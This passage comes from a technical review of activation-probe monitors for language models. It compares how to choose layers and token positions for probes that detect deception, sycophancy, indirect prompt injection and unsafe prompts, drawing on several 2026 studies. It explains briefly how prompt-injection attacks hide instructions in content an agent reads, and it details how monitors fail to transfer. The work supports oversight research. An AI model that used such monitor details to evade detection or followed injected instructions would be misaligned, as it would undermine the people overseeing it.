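For deception, the cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so the choice among these layers depended on differences of at most 0.004. The best probe at layer 12 scored 0.992 on a test set built like the training data, where honest and deceptive examples contain the same answer and differ only in the system prompt. On role-playing scenarios, where the answers themselves differ, the best score was 0.706. Cross-validation on training data this easy can't be used to tell which of the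 ten layers would transfer best. A designer could test transfer by choosing the layer on a second kind of data and keeping a third kind for the final test.

Choosing the layer with one kind of probe and then using another can also reduce accuracy somewhat. The sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their last words, and probes on the last token detected sycophancy best. But the researchers had chosen layer 19 using activations averaged over the whole reply, which dilutes that difference. They acknowledge a mild bias toward the difference of class means. Rerunning the final probe at a few of the top-scoring layers would address this with little compute.

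The high-stakes detector is also evidence against a universal best depth. The earlier paper *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* used the same training data with a larger model and chose layer 31 of 80, a depth of 39% compared with 62.5% here. Part of the difference may come from the selection method, since the earlier paper compared layers by the accuracy of a logistic probe.

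Best depths varied even more in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which probed eight models for indirect prompt injection. These attacks hide instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads through its tools. The probe had to predict, before the model began its reply, whether the latest tool result contained such an attack. Dong and colleagues trained the probes on eight combinations of task environment, attack and system prompt. The strictest test used 16 combinations in which all three were new.

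In the Qwen3.5 family, the best layer was 7 of 24 in the 2B model, 2 of 32 in the 9B model and 18 of 64 in the 27B model. It was layer 38 of 78 in the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 and a later layer in each of the other four models. AUROC at the best layers ranged from 0.934 to 0.979.

Dong and colleagues picked each of these layers by its score on the strict test, so the scores have the best-layer bias described earlier. The layers' positions are also uncertain, because the signal usually extended over several neighboring layers. For Qwen3-8B, the reported layer was 25 after training on English or Chinese data and 34 after training on both, but the AUROC on English was nearly the same, at 0.975 and 0.972 respectively. A peak at layer 2 therefore doesn't show that a probe halfway through the model would fail.

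For real use, they recommend sweeping the layers of each model on a small held-out calibration set. This doesn't require many labels. A Qwen3-8B probe trained on 256 examples reached an AUROC of 0.909 on the strict test.

A designer may not need a new layer sweep for every monitored model. Dong and colleagues ran other models' transcripts through Qwen3-8B and applied its existing probe. It did about as well as each model's own, so a small open model could monitor a closed one. This works for prompt injection because the attack is visible in the transcript. It might not work for a property that only the monitored model's activations reveal, such as an intention to deceive.

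### Loudness, a signal that needs no labels

A sweep needs labelled examples for each property. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, propose a way to choose layers and token positions without any. They use the Jacobian lens, described earlier, which turns a snapshot into probabilities for output tokens. The researcher lists the tokens that express a property, and the loudness at layer l and position i is

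loudness(l, i) = log( sum of P(v) over all tokens v in the list )

where P(v) is the probability that the lens gives to token v at that snapshot. If words such as "left" and "up" have a total probability of 0.04 at one layer and 0.10 at another, the loudness is −3.2 and −2.3. Averaging over texts and positions gives one value per layer, and the designer picks the loudest layer.

Dimofte and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which guided an agent through small mazes and reasoned in writing before each move. They started with a few words for the direction of movement and automatically expanded them into lists of 446 and 643 tokens. The probes predicted which of four moves the model would choose if its reasoning stopped at a given token, a task where guessing is right 25% of the time.

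In GPT-OSS-20B, layer 15 was the loudest. Probe accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, with 80.0% at layer 15 and 81.8% at the best layer, 17. In the Qwen model, layer 27 was the loudest and tied with layer 19 for the best accuracy, at 50.7%. The lens covered only nine of this model's layers. Choosing the loudest layer gave good accuracy in both models, but Dimofte and colleagues conclude that it didn't clearly improve on choosing the middle layer.

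Token position mattered much more than the choice among good layers. At every layer of GPT-OSS-20B, probes were 12 to 16 points more accurate on the loudest positions than on random ones. In the Qwen model, the gap reached 25 points.

Accuracy still rose with loudness after the researchers removed every direction word and the two tokens on either side, which suggests that loud positions aren't simply places where the model had just written "left". Loudness for a different property, the layout of the maze, didn't predict how well the probes read direction. Accuracy also rose with loudness for a label that didn't come from the model's own answer, namely whether the goal was to the left or right of the agent. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on loud positions read this label with 60% accuracy in the quietest tenth of tokens and 91% in the loudest tenth, compared with 50% for guessing.

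Loudness is more useful for deciding where to apply a probe than where to train it. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on loud positions scored 80.0% on loud positions and 60.9% on random ones. A probe trained on random positions scored 75.1% on loud positions and 65.5% on random ones, a smaller drop. The lens can't replace the probe. At layer 15, picking the move whose token the lens rated highest was 26.6% accurate.

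The method chooses layers without labels, but it saves less work than that suggests. The designer still needs labels to train and test the probe. Fitting the lenses also took most of the estimated 90 GPU hours needed to reproduce the experiments, although a lens can be reused for other properties of the same model. The evidence is limited to one environment and one property that the probes could read well. Probes for the maze layout performed too poorly to serve as a second test.

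### One layer or all of them

A probe that reads every layer removes the need to choose layers, but it has many more weights to fit. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, compared the two approaches on 20 base models from five families, using between 32 and one million labels.

On 14 publicly available safety datasets, a classifier based only on word frequencies had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00, and on seven of them the all-layer probe reached 0.90 with just 32 labels. Such datasets leave little room to compare probes, so Wu and Wei first made six harder ones from paired examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. The truth dataset, for example, pairs the statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" with a false version that names the Marine Corps.

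The single-layer probe is a logistic regression on the last token of the prompt. On the truth dataset with 100,000 labels, its best layer was at 64% to 80% of the depth in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from layer 18 of 28 in the 1.5B model to layer 64 of 80 in the 72B model. Using the best layer instead of the last lowered the probe error (one minus AUROC) by 0.018 to 0.085. A fixed depth near 70% would suit this task and model family well, but it may not suit others, since probes for prompt injection peaked at early layers in Qwen3.5.

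The all-layer probe follows the design of Cunningham and colleagues. It rescales each layer's vector, joins the vectors end to end and applies one weight to each number. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this takes 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 weights, against 3,584 for the single-layer probe. The all-layer probe scores every token, smooths the scores along the text and uses the highest smoothed score as its output.

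Wu and Wei found that two formulas describe the all-layer probe's error:

floor(N) = A · N^(−α)

error(N, D) = floor(N) + (0.5 − floor(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels, and A, α and B are constants fitted to each task and model family. The error starts at 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, and falls toward a floor that is lower for larger models. For truth in Qwen2.5, A is 0.147, α is 0.216 and B is 3,427. For the 7B model, which has 7.6 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000. The floor is 0.095, so labels beyond 100,000 would hardly help. Measured errors typically differ from the formula by about 0.03. The single-layer probe's error falls more gradually with more labels, so its formula needs one more constant.

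With few labels, the single-layer probe detected truth better than the all-layer probe at every size of Qwen2.5. On the 72B model with 32 labels, its AUROC was 0.28 higher. The all-layer probe first outperformed it at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC was higher by 0.08 on the 0.5B model but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models.

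A designer can also use the formulas to choose between the probes before training either one on a new model. When fitted to the smaller Qwen2.5 models, the formulas predicted that the two probes would be equally good on the 32B model at 9,300 labels, and the measured curves crossed at 9,100. In 200 random combinations of model and number of labels, choosing by the formulas gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time. A fixed rule of switching to the all-layer probe above 10,000 labels did so 68% of the time.

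This comparison doesn't isolate depth, because the all-layer probe also reads every token while the single-layer probe reads one. In another experiment, Wu and Wei tested the effect of extra tokens at a single layer by comparing the last token with a learned weighted average of the last 64 tokens. With 100 labels, the last token gave lower error by 0.028 to 0.065, depending on the model, but with 10,000 labels the weighted average gave lower error by 0.025 to 0.046.

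Reading more tokens at one layer therefore produces the same reversal as reading all layers and all tokens. On the 32B model with a million labels, the weighted average still led by 0.008, which is more than the all-layer probe's lead, although the two results come from different test sets. Reading all layers may contribute little to the all-layer probe's advantage, at least on large models.

### Combining layers at the same token

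Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, come closer to isolating depth. They trained detectors for unsafe prompts on nine instruction-tuned models with up to 70 billion parameters, and both their single-layer and multi-layer probes read the last token of the prompt. At each layer, a logistic probe gives the prompt a margin, a signed score that is positive on the safe side of the boundary. A second logistic regression then combines the margins m(1) to m(L):

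P(unsafe) = σ(v(1) m(1) + … + v(L) m(L) + c)

The function σ turns the sum into a probability, and the second stage has only one weight v per layer plus an offset c. Geometry-Lite, the paper's method, replaces the list of margins with 39 summaries, such as the lowest margin and the share of layers on the unsafe side. It computes these from the logistic margins and two other scores, one based on distances to the class means and one on the nearest training examples.

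The table gives averages over the nine models. The third column is the share of unsafe prompts caught when 5% of safe prompts cause false alarms. The last column gives results from training on six safety benchmarks and testing on the seventh, with each benchmark held out in turn.

| Method | AUROC | Unsafe prompts caught (%) | AUROC, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer, logistic | 0.941 | 68.6 | 0.842 |
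| All layers, class-mean scores | 0.911 | 57.4 | 0.889 |
| All layers, logistic margins | 0.954 | 74.7 | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 75.0 | 0.898 |

Combining the logistic margins raised AUROC by only 0.013, but it caught six more of every 100 unsafe prompts at the same false-alarm rate. The second gain matters more for a monitor, because most of the prompts it checks are harmless and frequent false alarms would make it unusable.

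Adding layers is not enough by itself, since class-mean scores from all layers did worse on familiar data than one well-chosen layer. On new benchmarks, though, they matched the combined logistic margins. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, they scored 0.877, against 0.799 for the logistic margins and 0.751 for the best single layer. A designer who compared methods only on familiar data would therefore have rejected class means, even though they transferred better to real users' prompts. Logistic boundaries in the late layers separated the training classes about 2.6 times as sharply as class means did, but on average they kept only 43% of that separation on a new benchmark, while class means kept all of theirs.

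Sim and Park also tested which of Geometry-Lite's summaries matter most. Summaries of which side of the boundary a prompt is on, and how far from it, reached an AUROC of 0.954 on their own. Summaries of how the margin moves toward the unsafe side from layer to layer reached 0.900 and added almost nothing to the first group. An unsafe prompt thus stands out mainly because many layers put it on the same side of the boundary.

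### What a gain from several layers shows

Combining probes from several layers can beat the best single layer even if every layer carries the same signal, because averaging the scores cancels some of the probes' errors. The gain therefore doesn't show that each layer holds a different part of the information. Suppose the probes at four layers each have an AUROC of 0.90, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because each probe was fitted to a limited sample. If the scores are normally distributed, averaging the four gives an AUROC of about 0.95. Sim and Park's finding that many layers agree about a prompt is consistent with the layers repeating the same signal.

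A joint probe can also use one layer to remove noise from another. Suppose a coordinate equals n at layer 9 and n + s at layer 10. Here s is +1 or −1 and encodes the property, while n is unrelated to it and varies between −10 and 10. A probe on layer 10 alone does poorly because n varies much more than s. Subtracting the layer 9 value from the layer 10 value leaves exactly s, so the joint probe is perfect even though that coordinate carries no information about the property at layer 9.

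A gain from combining layers shows only that, with a given kind of probe and a given amount of training data, several layers make a better detector than the best single layer tested. Given the data processing inequality, it does not show that an early layer lacks information that later layers contain.

To test whether layers complement each other, a designer could compare a combination of probes from different layers with a combination of probes from the same layer, each trained on a different sample of the data. If the probes from different layers do better, averaging out fitting errors can't be the whole reason. Adding labels is another test, because gains that come only from averaging should shrink as each probe becomes more precise. When probes were trained to detect truth in the largest Qwen2.5 models, the all-layer probe's lead had nearly vanished at a million labels, so one layer at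 one token held almost everything the all-layer probe could use.
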